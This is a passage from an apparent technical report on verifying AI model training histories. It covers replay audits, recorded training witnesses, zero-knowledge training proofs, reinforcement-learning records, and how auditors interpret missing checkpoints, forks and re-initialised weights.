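*SciCheck* provides a direct test of how well random replays work, although only on networks with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. The auditor replayed ten segments of 50 steps from each run. If the trainer had tampered with the gradients or the labels throughout the run, every segment was affected and the auditor always noticed. In other runs, the trainer stopped early and made up the rest of the record. The chance of missing this should be at most about (1 − s)¹⁰, where s is the fabricated share of the run:

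| Share of the run fabricated | Predicted to pass | Passed in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | None |

The 49% was for the image classifier. Nearly all of that excess was due to chance, since in 21 of the 22 fabricated runs that passed, none of the ten replayed segments was fabricated. Catching 95% of runs in which a tenth of the segments are fabricated would take 29 replays instead of ten.

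*SciCheck* also has a statistical judge, a model that compares the gradient statistics reported for a run with those from an honest run by the auditor. It was little better than chance at telling fabricated records from honest ones, because the trainer had copied genuine statistics. The judge also takes up most of the verification time, since the auditor has to do a complete training run to build it. Verification as a whole took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model, while the ten replays took less than 1.5 seconds. An auditor of a large model could leave out the judge and set the tolerance by replaying the same few segments on several kinds of GPU.

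### Which segments to replay

Suppose a run has N segments, f of them are false, and the auditor replays k at random. The chance that all the false ones escape is

C(N − f, k) / C(N, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Run P has 1,000 segments, and replaying 100 of them gives:

| False segments | Chance that all escape |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 29 | 4.5% |
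| 50 | 0.4% |

If ten segments are false, the auditor would have to replay about 260 to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. If only one is false, the auditor would have to replay 950 for the same chance, which takes almost as much computation as repeating the whole run.

Random replays therefore work well against a trainer who cuts corners throughout a run, but badly against a developer who substitutes one checkpoint. Replaying later segments doesn't help because, as Xia and colleagues point out, each later step may be computed correctly from the altered state and so pass a check of that step alone.

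The auditor can improve the odds by replaying more of the segments that look unusual, as Berghoff suggested. Xia and colleagues rank training steps by how sharply the loss changed and how far the weights moved, then draw part of the sample from the top of the ranking and the rest from all the remaining steps. Suppose an auditor with 100 replays draws 50 from the 100 most unusual segments of run P and the other 50 from all 950 segments not yet chosen. The auditor misses a single false segment 47% of the time if it is among those 100 and 95% of the time if it isn't. With a purely random sample, the auditor misses it 90% of the time.

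Whether the ranking helps depends on the kind of cheating. In tests on a model with 7 billion weights, the top of the ranking included 9 of 15 steps with a false learning rate but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. On a smaller model, the method reduced audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests with false learning rates but increased it by 38% in a test with skipped updates. Xia and colleagues set the number of replays using their knowledge of where the false steps were, which a real auditor wouldn't have. The developer also reports the figures used for the ranking and could smooth them out.

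Segments next to a fork, a merge or the released model are important enough to replay every time, because a single substitution there can change the answer to the auditor's question. In the example, the auditor should always replay the segment from S19 to S20, and the one from P1000 to S1, where the kind of training changes. A merge involves no training, so the auditor can check it by repeating the arithmetic.

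Fine-tuning usually takes far less computing than pretraining, so the auditor could probably replay all 20 segments of run S and randomly sample only run P. The sample would probably still miss a single false segment deep inside P, but the hundreds of segments of ordinary pretraining after it would probably erase much of what the model had learned there.

If the developer's record includes run R, replaying the first segment of that run provides another check on S20. Suppose S20's entry contains R50's weights. R1 came from the real S20, so a replay that starts from R50's weights should not produce R1. This replay is harder than the others because, in reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data.

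## Recording every training step, and proofs that keep the model secret

To replay a segment, an auditor needs full checkpoints that the developer has kept and the data used between them. Two designs from 2026 try to reduce this burden. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma built and tested a system that puts a recording program inside the training job, so the auditor needs only the program's output and the first and last checkpoints. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) propose proofs that would keep even the model's architecture secret, but their design is still a plan.

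### A fingerprint of the weights at every step

The recording program writes an entry for each update:

```
before   fingerprint of the weights, hash of the optimizer state
data     hash of the batch, and of every short passage in it
after    fingerprint of the weights, hash of the optimizer state
check    whether the program repeated this update, and the result
```

It signs each entry and includes the hash of the previous one. It can also send the entries to the auditor during the run, so that the auditor's copy serves as an anchor. The hashes of short passages let the auditor ask later whether the developer trained on a particular text.

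After recording the new weights' fingerprint, the program draws a random number that the developer can't predict. About 1% of the time, it then repeats the update and compares the results. It does this immediately, on the same GPUs and with the same compiled code, so nobody has to store old checkpoints or allow for differences in hardware. The program also measures the size of the compiled code, because a developer could otherwise hide training data inside it.

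To compute the fingerprint, the program multiplies each weight matrix W by a fixed matrix Q that has far fewer columns:

r = WQ, where QᵀQ = I

The columns of Q are random directions of length 1, at right angles to each other. Projecting W onto them turns each row into a few numbers, each a weighted sum of all the weights in the row. For a row with weights 1 and 2 and a single direction (0.6, 0.8), the projection is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. Changing either weight alone changes the result, but changing both, to 1.8 and 1.4, leaves it at 2.2.

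In general, with *l* directions, a change to a row can stay hidden only if it alters at least *l* + 1 weights. If Q has 41 columns, a hidden change has to alter at least 42 of the row's 4,096 weights.

The auditor can use the same Q to link a later checkpoint to the record. Given the final weights, the auditor computes WQ and looks for a matching entry, which identifies the step that produced them. A file hash could do this only if the developer had hashed the full weights at every step. Projection is much faster because GPUs multiply matrices very quickly, and the cryptographic hash then has to process only the small result. The program computes a full hash of the weights only when the developer saves a checkpoint.

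A tiny change in the weights also produces only a tiny change in r, so projections can be compared within a tolerance. Hashing r, as the published algorithm does, removes this advantage, although Liu and Sharma's tests compare the projections themselves, with a tolerance of about one part in 100,000. A record that must remain usable after a change of hardware should therefore include r as well as its hash. Even then, rounding M to 16 bits would typically change r by about one part in a thousand, so the auditor would have to check that conversion separately.

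### What the tests found

Liu and Sharma tested language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For the largest, split across two GPUs, recording increased training time by at most 19% and GPU memory use by at most 11%. The overhead was lowest when the GPUs spent much of their time communicating, because the program could copy data in the meantime. An extra 19% of training time would be expensive for run P but probably acceptable for run S. Nobody has tried the system on thousands of GPUs.

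In one set of experiments, researchers replaced, added or removed training sequences at random points in a run. Checking 1% of updates caught nearly every change large enough to poison a model, including additions, which the memorisation test often misses.

These results depend on the changes being spread over many updates. Suppose the developer swaps in R50's weights during the last update of run S. The program ensures that the weights don't change between updates, so the swap has to happen within one, and the chance that the program repeats that update is only 1%. An auditor should insist that the program always repeat the last few updates. Keeping the projections would also help, because the distance between two projections indicates roughly how far the weights moved, and a jump from S19 to R50 would probably stand out.

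Liu and Sharma also tampered with the weights of a 100-million-weight model. The fingerprint detected random changes almost every time. They then tried to change the model's behaviour on chosen texts using only weight changes that would leave the fingerprint the same in exact arithmetic. The fingerprint still detected every attempt they report, presumably because of rounding, so a more careful attacker might evade it.

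The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than the test results. If a hidden change alters 42 of a billion weights, the proof guarantees only about a 4 in 10 billion chance of catching it. Such a small change would probably have little effect on the model, but the proof doesn't show that.

### Can the developer forge the recording program?

The recording program runs on the developer's own computers and contains the keys it uses to produce signatures. A developer who extracted them could sign a false record of any run. Liu and Sharma try to prevent this with white-box cryptography, which scrambles a program so that its owner can run it but can't find the keys inside. They explicitly assume that the trainer can't imitate, copy or modify this part of the program without breaking the record.

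That is a lot to assume about a developer with a strong motive to cheat. Cryptographers broke an early white-box version of the AES cipher in 2004. Liu and Sharma tested their own program by giving it to the AI model Kimi K3 and asking for a valid but false record, which the model failed to produce after eight hours. They call this a minimal exercise, not a professional security audit. A large AI company could spend months on the problem with specialists and stronger models. The program also shares a Python environment with the developer's code and protects that environment only on a "best-effort" basis.

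The signatures are therefore good protection against a careless or moderately determined cheater, but not against a leading AI company. In their formal proofs, Liu and Sharma assume a stronger arrangement in which the recording program runs inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that produces a cryptographic proof that a program ran correctly. They used white-box cryptography instead because it is faster. The program could also run on protected hardware, as Atlas does.

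As with the fine-tuning proofs, even an unforgeable record of run S doesn't cover run P, so the auditor needs a record of run P too.

### Proving small samples of the training

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust a program on the developer's computers, because nobody can feasibly construct a valid proof of a false statement. But proving all of a large training run is far too slow. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much longer and more complex than running a finished model, and often involves randomness. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system, Kaizen, takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of the image classifier VGG-11.

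Liang and colleagues avoid this overhead by leaving training out of the proof. The developer commits to a checkpoint, the auditor chooses test texts, and the developer proves, without revealing the weights, how well the checkpoint predicts those texts. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. An auditor could use this method to test a secret model, but the proof doesn't depend on how the developer trained it, so it could distinguish S20 from R50 only if their scores differed.

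Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues instead propose proving small, randomly chosen parts of the training. Their design covers pretraining of dense models, which use all their weights for every word. Before training, the developer publishes

h = H( H(spec) ‖ root(dataset) ‖ root(w₀) )

Here w₀ is the initial weights, and "spec" is a complete description of one training step, including the order in which the GPUs add numbers. The auditor sees only the hash of the spec. The developer then proves one complete training step on examples that the auditor picks at random from the committed dataset. This proof shows that the spec matches a computation the developer's GPUs can perform.

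During training, the GPUs compute Merkle roots for six arrays in every layer: its input, its output and four intermediate results. Llama 3.1 405B, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use as their example, has 126 layers, so each step produces 756 roots, which go into a hash chain.

The developer supplies all of these roots and could invent a consistent set for a run that never happened. The auditor therefore attaches a device to the network between the servers to hash the messages they exchange, and the committed arrays have to match those messages. The device also counts rounds of communication, which would reveal extra training steps. It can't capture traffic between GPUs in the same server, and nobody has yet settled on a reliable way to match the raw network data to the arrays.

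The auditor can then challenge any step:

1. The auditor picks an array from that step and some random entries in it.
2. The developer reloads the weights from that step, repeats the computation and feeds the results into a zero-knowledge virtual machine.
3. The virtual machine checks that the values match the published roots and that the chosen entries follow from the inputs, including the rounding.
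4. The auditor receives a proof of about 200 KB without seeing any of the values.

With 4,605 entries, the chance of missing an error that affects 1% of an array is about 10⁻²⁰. This applies only to arrays the auditor checks. As with ordinary replays, a single false step in a long run would probably go undetected.

### What deterministic training and the proofs would cost

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate these costs for the 405-billion-weight model:

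| Item | Estimated cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic training | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-weight model |
| Hashing the arrays | 0.5–1.5% | Assumes faster software, since a test version added 1.6–3.3% |
| Weights from the last 100 steps | 81 TB of storage | 810 GB per step |
| Proofs for about 10,600 challenges | 0.33% of the training budget | Assumed proving speed |

Training has to be deterministic because the developer must reproduce the committed values exactly. On eight H100 GPUs, determinism slowed training by 1.6% with texts of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2% with texts of 8,192. Almost all the extra time came from the attention mechanism, which relates each token to the others. RepOps has much higher overheads, of 67% or more, but it gives identical results on different types of GPU, while this method fixes the software for one type.

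The slowdown could be larger for a 405-billion-weight model. Developers usually split each layer of such a model across several GPUs, which must then add up their partial results. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found two deterministic settings for this step, which reduced communication speed by 64% and 89%. They expect custom software to avoid most of this loss but haven't built it.

Hardware faults are another difficulty. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a run of this size would have between 100 and 1,000 undetected calculation errors. A single error looks the same as tampering, so an auditor can't treat every failed check as fraud.

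The 81 TB covers only the weights. Replaying an update also requires Adam's running averages, which would bring the total to about 405 TB at the precision assumed earlier. To check older steps, the developer would have to rebuild them from saved checkpoints.

These are all estimates for a system that doesn't exist yet. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a working prototype would take about three years, and they list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving that backpropagation, which calculates the gradients, was done correctly in the arithmetic GPUs actually use. Nobody has done this for a complete language model, and if it turns out to be impractical, they would have to redesign the system.

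### Why reinforcement learning is harder to record

Both designs are easiest to apply when the training data exists before the run. Shavit suggested requiring developers to commit to the data before training, when they don't yet know what weights will result, which makes forgery much harder. The developer can't commit to run R's data beforehand, because the model generates it during the run by attempting tasks with weights that keep changing.

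The developer can still commit to part of the record before run R begins:

| Item | When the developer can commit to it |
|---|---|
| Tasks, starting files and tool software | Before the run |
| Reward code, or the weights of a model that assigns rewards | Before the run |
| Random seeds and sampling settings | Before the run |
| The model's actions | As the model takes them |
| Tool responses | As they arrive |
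| Rewards, and which tokens the model learns from | After each attempt |
| The checkpoint that produced each part of an attempt | During the run |

*VeriGraph* (2026), a system for training data-analysis agents, shows why several of these items matter, since someone with only the text of the agents' attempts couldn't reproduce the training. It gives each task its own workspace and records which tokens the model wrote, so that the model learns from its own actions and not from the tools' responses. An attempt with no successful tool call, or no answer within the allowed number of turns, contributes nothing to the update.

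*Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) says that developers typically discard even the text of the model's attempts, known as rollouts, after the round of updates that uses them. A later auditor would have to generate them again.

Regenerating rollouts takes a lot of compute and may not give the same text. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that generating rollouts takes up most of the time in reinforcement learning, and that software for speeding this up can change how likely the model is to take each action. *RollVerify* (2026) describes systems that pause unfinished rollouts while they update the model and then continue them with the new weights, so one rollout can contain parts written by several successive checkpoints. Tools add variation too, since a web search may return different results a week later.

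Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list reinforcement learning as an open problem. They suggest starting with maths and coding tasks, where a fixed program can calculate the reward and recorded seeds would make the model's answers repeatable. Their outline doesn't mention tool responses, which a record of run R would also have to include. *Training Witnesses* could in principle record R's updates by treating the rollouts as ordinary data, but the record wouldn't show where the rollouts came from.

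### What this means for finding run R

An auditor checking the claim that M is S20 doesn't need to replay all of run R, because M's declared ancestors are all in runs P and S, which are much easier to check. If the developer kept R's rollouts, the auditor can replay R's first segment as a further check on S20 without regenerating them.

The greater risk is reinforcement learning that the developer records as supervised fine-tuning. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, each attempt moves the weights in proportion to

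A · ∇ log p(attempt)

where p is the probability that the model gives to its own actions, and A measures how good the result was. If A is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, this is the same calculation as supervised fine-tuning on the successful attempts. A developer could let the model try tasks with tools, keep the successes and record each update as imitation of worked examples. A replay would confirm every step, and so would a zero-knowledge proof that checked only the calculation.

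If the developer committed to S's complete dataset by giving an outside party its hash before the run began, and the updates used only that data, the examples can't be attempts by S's later checkpoints. The developer could still work in rounds, collecting successful attempts from one checkpoint, committing to them and starting another "supervised" run. The record would then show a series of short runs, each with a new dataset committed after the previous run ended. An auditor who sees this pattern should ask who or what wrote the examples.

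Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that a developer could also commit to a claim that training includes no reinforcement learning and prove it without revealing the rest of the specification. The proof would cover only the run the developer recorded, and it would be useful for this audit only if its definition of reinforcement learning included selecting a model's own successful attempts.

A rule might limit reinforcement learning instead of banning it. Shavit lists the fraction of training steps that use it among the things a verifier could check. The auditor would then need reliable records of R itself. Counting steps could also make the run look much smaller than it was, because most of the computation goes into generating the attempts.

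## Missing checkpoints and unexplained forks

An auditor can replay only the segments that appear in the record. If the developer left a run out or deleted its files, the auditor has to notice that something is missing. Every checkpoint includes details such as a step count, a date and a learning rate, and a hidden stretch of training usually disturbs at least one of them. Crashes, hardware changes and failed experiments can disturb them too, and every large run has some of these.

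### How real runs restart and fork

Meta published an unusually frank early record of training OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) count at least 35 manual restarts over two months because of hardware failures, and estimate more than 70 automatic ones. When the loss started to climb, the team returned to an earlier checkpoint, lowered the learning rate and continued from there. It also tried a simpler optimizer, found that progress stalled, and switched back. Each return to an earlier checkpoint creates a fork between an abandoned branch and the one that leads to the final model.

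Two years later, Meta had automated most of this work. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training the 405-billion-weight model, but only three required significant manual work. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of the 419 unplanned interruptions.

The most detailed recent record is *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest has 375 billion weights. When its loss jumped during pretraining, the team usually reloaded the latest checkpoint, which loses at most 250 steps. In 40 cases the run went back further, by up to 4,217 steps. At one point it restarted from the checkpoint at step 200,500 more than forty times, failing soon afterwards each time, until the team returned to step 200,000. More than forty branches therefore start at that checkpoint,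 and none of them leads to the released model.

Abandoned branches can also be very long. Marin, an open lab that publishes its experiments as it runs them, had trained a 32-billion-weight model for 80,000 steps when sudden jumps in the loss became unmanageable. Two attempts to rescue the run from that checkpoint failed, one with a rebuilt optimizer state and one with a different optimizer. A third attempt, which changed the architecture, succeeded. At step 160,000 the run forked again. The first version of the final stage, Bison, trained for 32,000 steps on about 1.07 trillion tokens, but its data turned out to include test questions from a maths benchmark. The team went back to step 160,000 and trained for another 32,000 steps with cleaner data. This second version, Mantis, became the released model. Bison was a sixth as long as the released model's entire training. An auditor who found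 Bison's files without an explanation would see a complete model with a trillion tokens of undeclared training.

Developers also fork the late stages of training on purpose. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) ran the middle stage twice in parallel and merged the results. They used a single run for the next stage, which extended the length of text the model could handle, but ran each later stage of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning several times with different learning rates and other settings. They produced three families of models from one base model. The members of one family, RL-Zero, came from applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, which had not gone through any itself.

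### Signals in the checkpoints

| Signal | What a gap looks like | Innocent causes |
|---|---|---|
| Step counter | Numbers are missing, repeat or start again | Routine deletion, a rollback, a new stage |
| Timestamps | More time passed than the declared steps need | Broken hardware, waiting for free machines |
| Learning rate | It differs from the declared schedule | A lower rate after a rollback, a planned increase for a new stage |
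| Optimizer state | The running averages start again from zero or don't fit the recent data | A new stage that keeps only the weights, a change of optimizer |
| Data position | It doesn't equal the steps multiplied by the batch size | A change of batch size or data mix |
| Weight movement | The weights moved much further than in neighbouring segments | A higher learning rate, a jump in the loss, new data |

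Step counters often restart for ordinary reasons. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists Olmo 3 checkpoints from three training stages, each with its own count, that run to steps 1,413,814, 47,600 and 11,921. Marin's Bison and Mantis both ended at step 192,000, so a step number alone doesn't identify a checkpoint. The Adam optimizer usually keeps a separate count of its updates. If a file is labeled step 2,000 and Adam's count is 7,000, the label leaves out 5,000 updates. Comparing the two numbers mainly catches careless errors, because a developer can edit both.

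Timestamps show how much unrecorded training could fit into a gap between checkpoints. Suppose run S takes 30 seconds per step and saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, which is every 50 minutes. If checkpoint S20 was saved three days after S19, the same machines had time for about 8,500 other steps. But broken machines or a wait in a queue may also explain the delay. The notes titled *OPT-175B* estimate that Meta's job was running only 51.7% to 58.9% of the time. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes a shared cluster where every new job had to wait until enough machines were free.

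The speed of a running job is much steadier. Meta's varied by 1–2% with the time of day, because the chips ran slower in the midday heat. Speed can still change abruptly when the hardware changes. Olmo 3's larger model, for example, moved from 512 GPUs to 1,024 after nine and a half days. An auditor should therefore ask for logs from the software that assigns jobs to machines. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reconstructed two pretraining runs from logs of when each job started and ended and which steps it covered. Similar logs for a three-day gap would show whether the machines were idle. But if R ran on other machines, S would have no gap.

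A learning rate that rises again after falling is typical of a new run, including an undeclared one, but Marin openly raised the rate this way while training an earlier, 8-billion-weight model. Its first schedule lowered the rate for 1,000 of every 10,000 steps and then raised it again. Later, after finishing what it had planned as a final stage, the team found that it had more computing time and raised the rate tenfold to continue. Settings can also change while the loss curve stays smooth. AI Council's *Model Systems*, a conference listing, describes a 400-billion-weight model that trained without any jumps in the loss, although its team made six changes at once partway through.

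The **optimizer state** mostly reflects recent gradients. OPT-175B and the K2-Horizon models used Adam with β₂ = 0.95, so after *n* steps the old average of squared gradients keeps only 0.95ⁿ of its weight, which is about half after 14 steps and 0.6% after 100. With checkpoints 250 steps apart, almost nothing in one checkpoint's averages comes from before the previous checkpoint, so comparing the two can't show whether training was continuous. Adam's update count may still reveal a reset. The averages can also be checked against the most recent batches. If a developer put R50's weights into S20's file and kept S20's averages, gradients computed with those weights on S's last few dozen batches would probably not match the averages.

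Resets are also a normal part of training. The largest K2-Horizon model began its second phase of pretraining from the weights alone. It started a new step count, and its learning rate climbed back to its peak over 1,000 steps. When Marin changed the architecture of its 32-billion-weight model, it kept the optimizer state but also raised the learning rate gradually.

The **data position** is a reliable check only if the record includes every change of batch size and data mix, with its step number. For example, Marin's 32-billion-parameter run used batches of 8,192 sequences, except between steps 18,500 and 21,010, when it had fewer chips and used 7,680. By step 80,000 it had processed 654,074,880 sequences. An auditor who assumed a constant batch size would expect 655,360,000 and wrongly conclude that about 5.3 billion tokens were missing.

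### How far the weights can move

The distance between neighbouring checkpoints is the signal most closely tied to training itself. When Choi and colleagues joined two GPT-2 runs into one false record, this distance jumped at the join. But they describe several ways to hide such a jump. A developer could split it into smaller jumps by inserting averages of the two end checkpoints, although the memorisation test exposes these averages. A developer could also replace some of the declared data with undeclared data in training, or use a lower learning rate than the one recorded.

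Adam also limits how far any weight can move. Each update moves a weight by η·m̂/√v̂, and with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95 the fraction m̂/√v̂ can't exceed

(1 − β₁) / √((1 − β₂)(1 − β₁²/β₂)) ≈ 1.17

whatever the gradients are. Over a segment of *n* steps with learning rates η₁ to ηₙ, this gives

|w_end − w_start| ≤ 1.17 × (η₁ + η₂ + … + ηₙ)

plus a small allowance for weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. The limit assumes that the averages at the start are genuine. If even one weight moved further, the declared steps can't have produced the checkpoint. Honest training normally stays far below the limit because successive updates partly cancel out, so comparison with neighbouring segments is more sensitive, though less conclusive.

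### If R's checkpoints exist but the developer didn't declare them

Suppose the auditor finds 50 checkpoints in the developer's storage that nobody mentioned. Their step count restarts, their learning rate rises gradually at first, and their data position refers to a list of tasks instead of a set of worked examples. The first is very close to S20, and its lineage entry, if it has one, lists S20 as its parent, so S20 has an unexplained child.

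R's existence alone doesn't count against M, because S20 could be in the same position as Olmo 3's base model. The auditor should run the declared conversion on S20 and compare the result's hash with M's. If they match, and a replay from S19 confirms S20, then R is a side branch and the declaration about M is true.

The auditor should still report the omission, because a developer who left out one run may have left out others, possibly including ancestors of M. R is less worrying if it was a failed experiment than if it is a second product that the company plans to sell under the same contract.

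### If R's checkpoints are gone

Now suppose the developer has deleted R. S20 no longer has a visible child, but the hash of the converted S20 doesn't match M's. The auditor should first rule out a harmless difference in rounding. Rounding to BF16 changes a weight near 0.01 by at most about 0.00003. If many such weights differ by ten times as much, rounding doesn't explain the mismatch.

The developer then says that the team forgot to list a final 40 steps of fine-tuning, at run S's constant learning rate of 0.00001. The auditor can test this explanation. In this invented case, each of S's 100-step segments moved the weights by about one unit of distance. Forty steps should move them by about 0.4 units if every update points the same way, or 0.63 if the directions are random, since random movement grows with the square root of the number of steps. M is 3.2 units from S20. At S's usual pace,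 that would take at least 320 steps, or about 1,000 if the directions are random. The limit on single weights gives a second test:

1.17 × 40 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.00047

One weight that differs by clearly more than this, after allowing for rounding, is enough to refute the explanation.

This shows that M had more training than the developer admitted, but not what kind, because a thousand steps of fine-tuning on invoices could move the weights as far as R did.

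A small distance doesn't clear M of suspicion either. Developers often use much lower learning rates for reinforcement learning than for fine-tuning. If R took 1,000 steps at a rate of 0.000001, its learning rates add up to 0.001, the same as 100 steps at S's rate of 0.00001. The developer could then attribute the change to 100 extra steps of fine-tuning, and the limit on single weights couldn't refute that claim.

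If the developer instead saved R50 under S20's name before deleting R, M would match that file, and the change in weights from S19 might be the only anomaly left in the checkpoints.

Job logs, training curves and backups may remain after R's checkpoints are deleted. The K2-Horizon team, for example, copies completed checkpoints from its cluster to Amazon's cloud storage, so deleting the local files would not remove those copies.

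### Why developers delete checkpoints

Most missing checkpoints are missing because they are enormous. Training in mixed precision typically uses 14 bytes per weight:

| Part of the saved state | Bytes per weight |
|---|---|
| 16-bit weights, used for most of the arithmetic | 2 |
| 32-bit master copy, which the optimizer updates | 4 |
| Adam's average of the gradients | 4 |
| Adam's average of their squares | 4 |

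For a model with 405 billion weights, this comes to about 5.7 TB. The 4 TB figure in earlier examples left out the master copy. The software can recompute the 16-bit weights from the master copy, but dropping them would save only a seventh of the space.

| What the developer keeps | Run P (1,000) | Run S (20) | Run R (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full checkpoints | 5.7 PB | 113 TB | 284 TB |
| 16-bit weights only | 810 TB | 16 TB | 41 TB |
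| 192-byte lineage entries | 192 KB | 4 KB | 10 KB |

Storing all of P's full checkpoints would cost about $113,000 a month, assuming a price of two cents per gigabyte per month. Few developers would pay that for files they never expect to open again.

Published training projects are much more selective about which checkpoints they keep. The K2-Horizon team saves a checkpoint about every 250 steps but usually keeps only one per 5,000 steps long term. Over the 450,000 pretraining steps of its largest model, that works out to about 1,800 checkpoints saved and about 90 kept. Marin kept a permanent checkpoint every 20,000 steps for its 8-billion-weight model and deleted temporary checkpoints as it saved new ones. An auditor who treated every missing checkpoint as suspicious would flag both teams for routinely deleting most of their checkpoints.

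Deleting checkpoints makes replay coarser. With only one checkpoint left per 5,000 steps, the shortest segment an auditor can replay between saved checkpoints becomes 20 times as long. For the largest K2-Horizon model, that segment is about 1.1% of pretraining instead of 0.06%.

Storage costs explain why P437 is missing, but they do little to justify losing S20 or R50, since full copies of both would take about 11 TB, or 0.2% of what P needs. A developer should therefore write down a retention rule before training starts and send it to the auditor. If the rule is to keep every 20th checkpoint and the last one of each run, the developer would keep 50 checkpoints from P, S20 from S, and R20, R40 and R50 from R. An auditor would then expect R17 to be missing, but the developer would need to explain a missing R50. The rule should also cover the checkpoints on either side of a fork, because a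 replay from S20 to R1 needs both.

### Closing a branch

A lineage record could prevent many of these disputes by stating what happened to each branch. S20's own entry can't list its children, so the developer would add a closing entry when work on a branch stops:

```
branch     run R, which starts at the entry for S20
last       hash of the entry for R50
outcome    abandoned, because scores on invoices fell
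files      deleted on 3 June under the retention rule
evidence   hashes of all 50 checkpoints, job logs, test scores
```

The closing entry goes into the same Merkle tree as the others, with a signature and an anchor, so the developer can't quietly change the outcome later. The contents depend on what happened:

| Outcome | What the closing entry adds | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Released | Hashes of the released files and of any conversion | Whether the public files match |
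| Abandoned | The reason, the test scores and the last checkpoint's hash | Whether a later entry names the branch as a parent |
| Merged | The hash of the merged model's entry | Whether that entry lists this branch among its parents |
| Deleted | The hash of every deleted checkpoint and the rule that allowed it | Whether M, or a file found later, is one of them |

A branch can have more than one outcome. The developer in the example abandoned R and then deleted it. If the developer later finds and uses a backup, a new entry should reopen the branch.

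For a deleted checkpoint, the record should include two hashes of the weights, one at full precision and one after rounding to the released model's format. The auditor can then compare M's hash with the whole list in seconds. Without the second hash, nobody could tell whether M is a rounded copy of R50, because the original needed for the conversion would be gone. It would also be useful to record the projections described in *Training Witnesses*, which preserve rough distances between checkpoints after the files are gone. None of this helps if the developer entered false hashes from the start.

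Closing entries need not take much work. Software that restarts a job can write one automatically, and a restart that saved no new checkpoint needs only a line with the time, the cause and the step it returned to. People would have to write entries only for longer branches such as Bison, and some teams already do something similar. Marin's model card lists its failed rescue attempts by experiment number alongside the successful stages. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes an earlier 65-billion-weight model whose developers rolled training back after two harmful jumps in the loss and kept records of both for other researchers to study.

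### What an open branch means

A branch is open if the record shows that it began but not how it ended. An open branch is weak evidence of cheating by itself, because honest teams start many branches and forget some. Its significance for M depends mostly on the other checks. If M matches S20 and the replay from S19 succeeds, an open run R is poor record-keeping, and the auditor can accept the claim about M while reporting the omission. If M doesn't match S20, the auditor should investigate R first and ask for its remaining checkpoints, code and job logs.

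Sometimes the developer can't or won't supply them. Baker and colleagues note that rules can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or as a procedural violation in itself. The procedural approach suits lineage records better. A contract could require the developer to close every branch within 30 days of its last checkpoint and keep the supporting logs for several years. An open branch would then be a breach whatever its cause, and the auditor wouldn't have to prove what R contained. Treating every late entry as proof of forbidden training would be harsh, since a small team could lose its logs in a disk failure.

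The rule works only for branches that left some trace, so it cannot account for a run that was never recorded. For R, the auditor should report what the evidence supports. If M differs from S20 and the files that could explain the difference are gone, the developer's declaration is false, but the auditor cannot tell whether M had agentic training. A buyer whose contract forbids such training would be justified in refusing M on those grounds.

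## Re-initialised branches and testing ancestry from the weights

A developer who can't explain a gap in M's history may say the gap doesn't matter because M came from a new run that began with fresh random weights. If that is true, run R is irrelevant to M, even if R's files are on the same disks. A good record of how the new run began can support the claim. Without one, an auditor can still compare M's weights with those of older models.

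### Replacing some or all of the weights

"We re-initialised the model" can mean several things, and most of them leave the old model among M's ancestors:

| Change | Weights that carry over | What the link should include |
|---|---|---|
| Full re-initialisation | None | A new genesis record and no parent |
| New embeddings | All the layers, and sometimes the embeddings of tokens that both vocabularies share | Parent, new tokenizer, replaced rows, seed |
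| Replaced layers | All the other layers | Parent, names of the replaced tensors, seed |
| Added layers | Most or all of the old layers, sometimes twice | Parent, the source of each layer, seed for any random ones |
| Dense-to-expert conversion | Usually the attention weights, and copies of the feed-forward weights | Parent, the source of each expert, seed for the router |

The embeddings are a table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Developers replace some or all of it when they change the tokenizer, for example to handle a new language better. In Llama 3.1 405B, the input and output tables together hold about 4.2 billion weights, or 1% of the model. A developer who replaced both could truthfully claim to have re-initialised part of the model, but the other 99% of the weights would still come from the parent.

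Added layers may start with random weights, like the ones that Cursor trained to predict several words ahead, or they may be copies of existing layers. The Korean company Upstage made SOLAR-10.7B from a 32-layer model with the weights of Mistral 7B. It duplicated the model, removed the last eight layers from one copy and the first eight from the other, and stacked the two remaining sets of 24 layers. It then trained the resulting 48-layer model further. Although this model was larger than the original, none of its layers started with random weights.

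In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has several feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. Upcycling converts a dense model, which has one such block per layer, into a mixture-of-experts model by copying that block into every expert and adding a randomly initialised router. Further training then makes the experts differ.

An auditor can easily check all the partial changes if the developer recorded them properly. The auditor copies the listed tensors from the parent, generates the random ones from the seed and compares the hashes, as with a format conversion. If even one layer comes from R50, run R is among M's ancestors. The record should at least show the parties that the layer was inherited, though whether one layer is enough to break a contract is a separate question.

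### The genesis record and its seed

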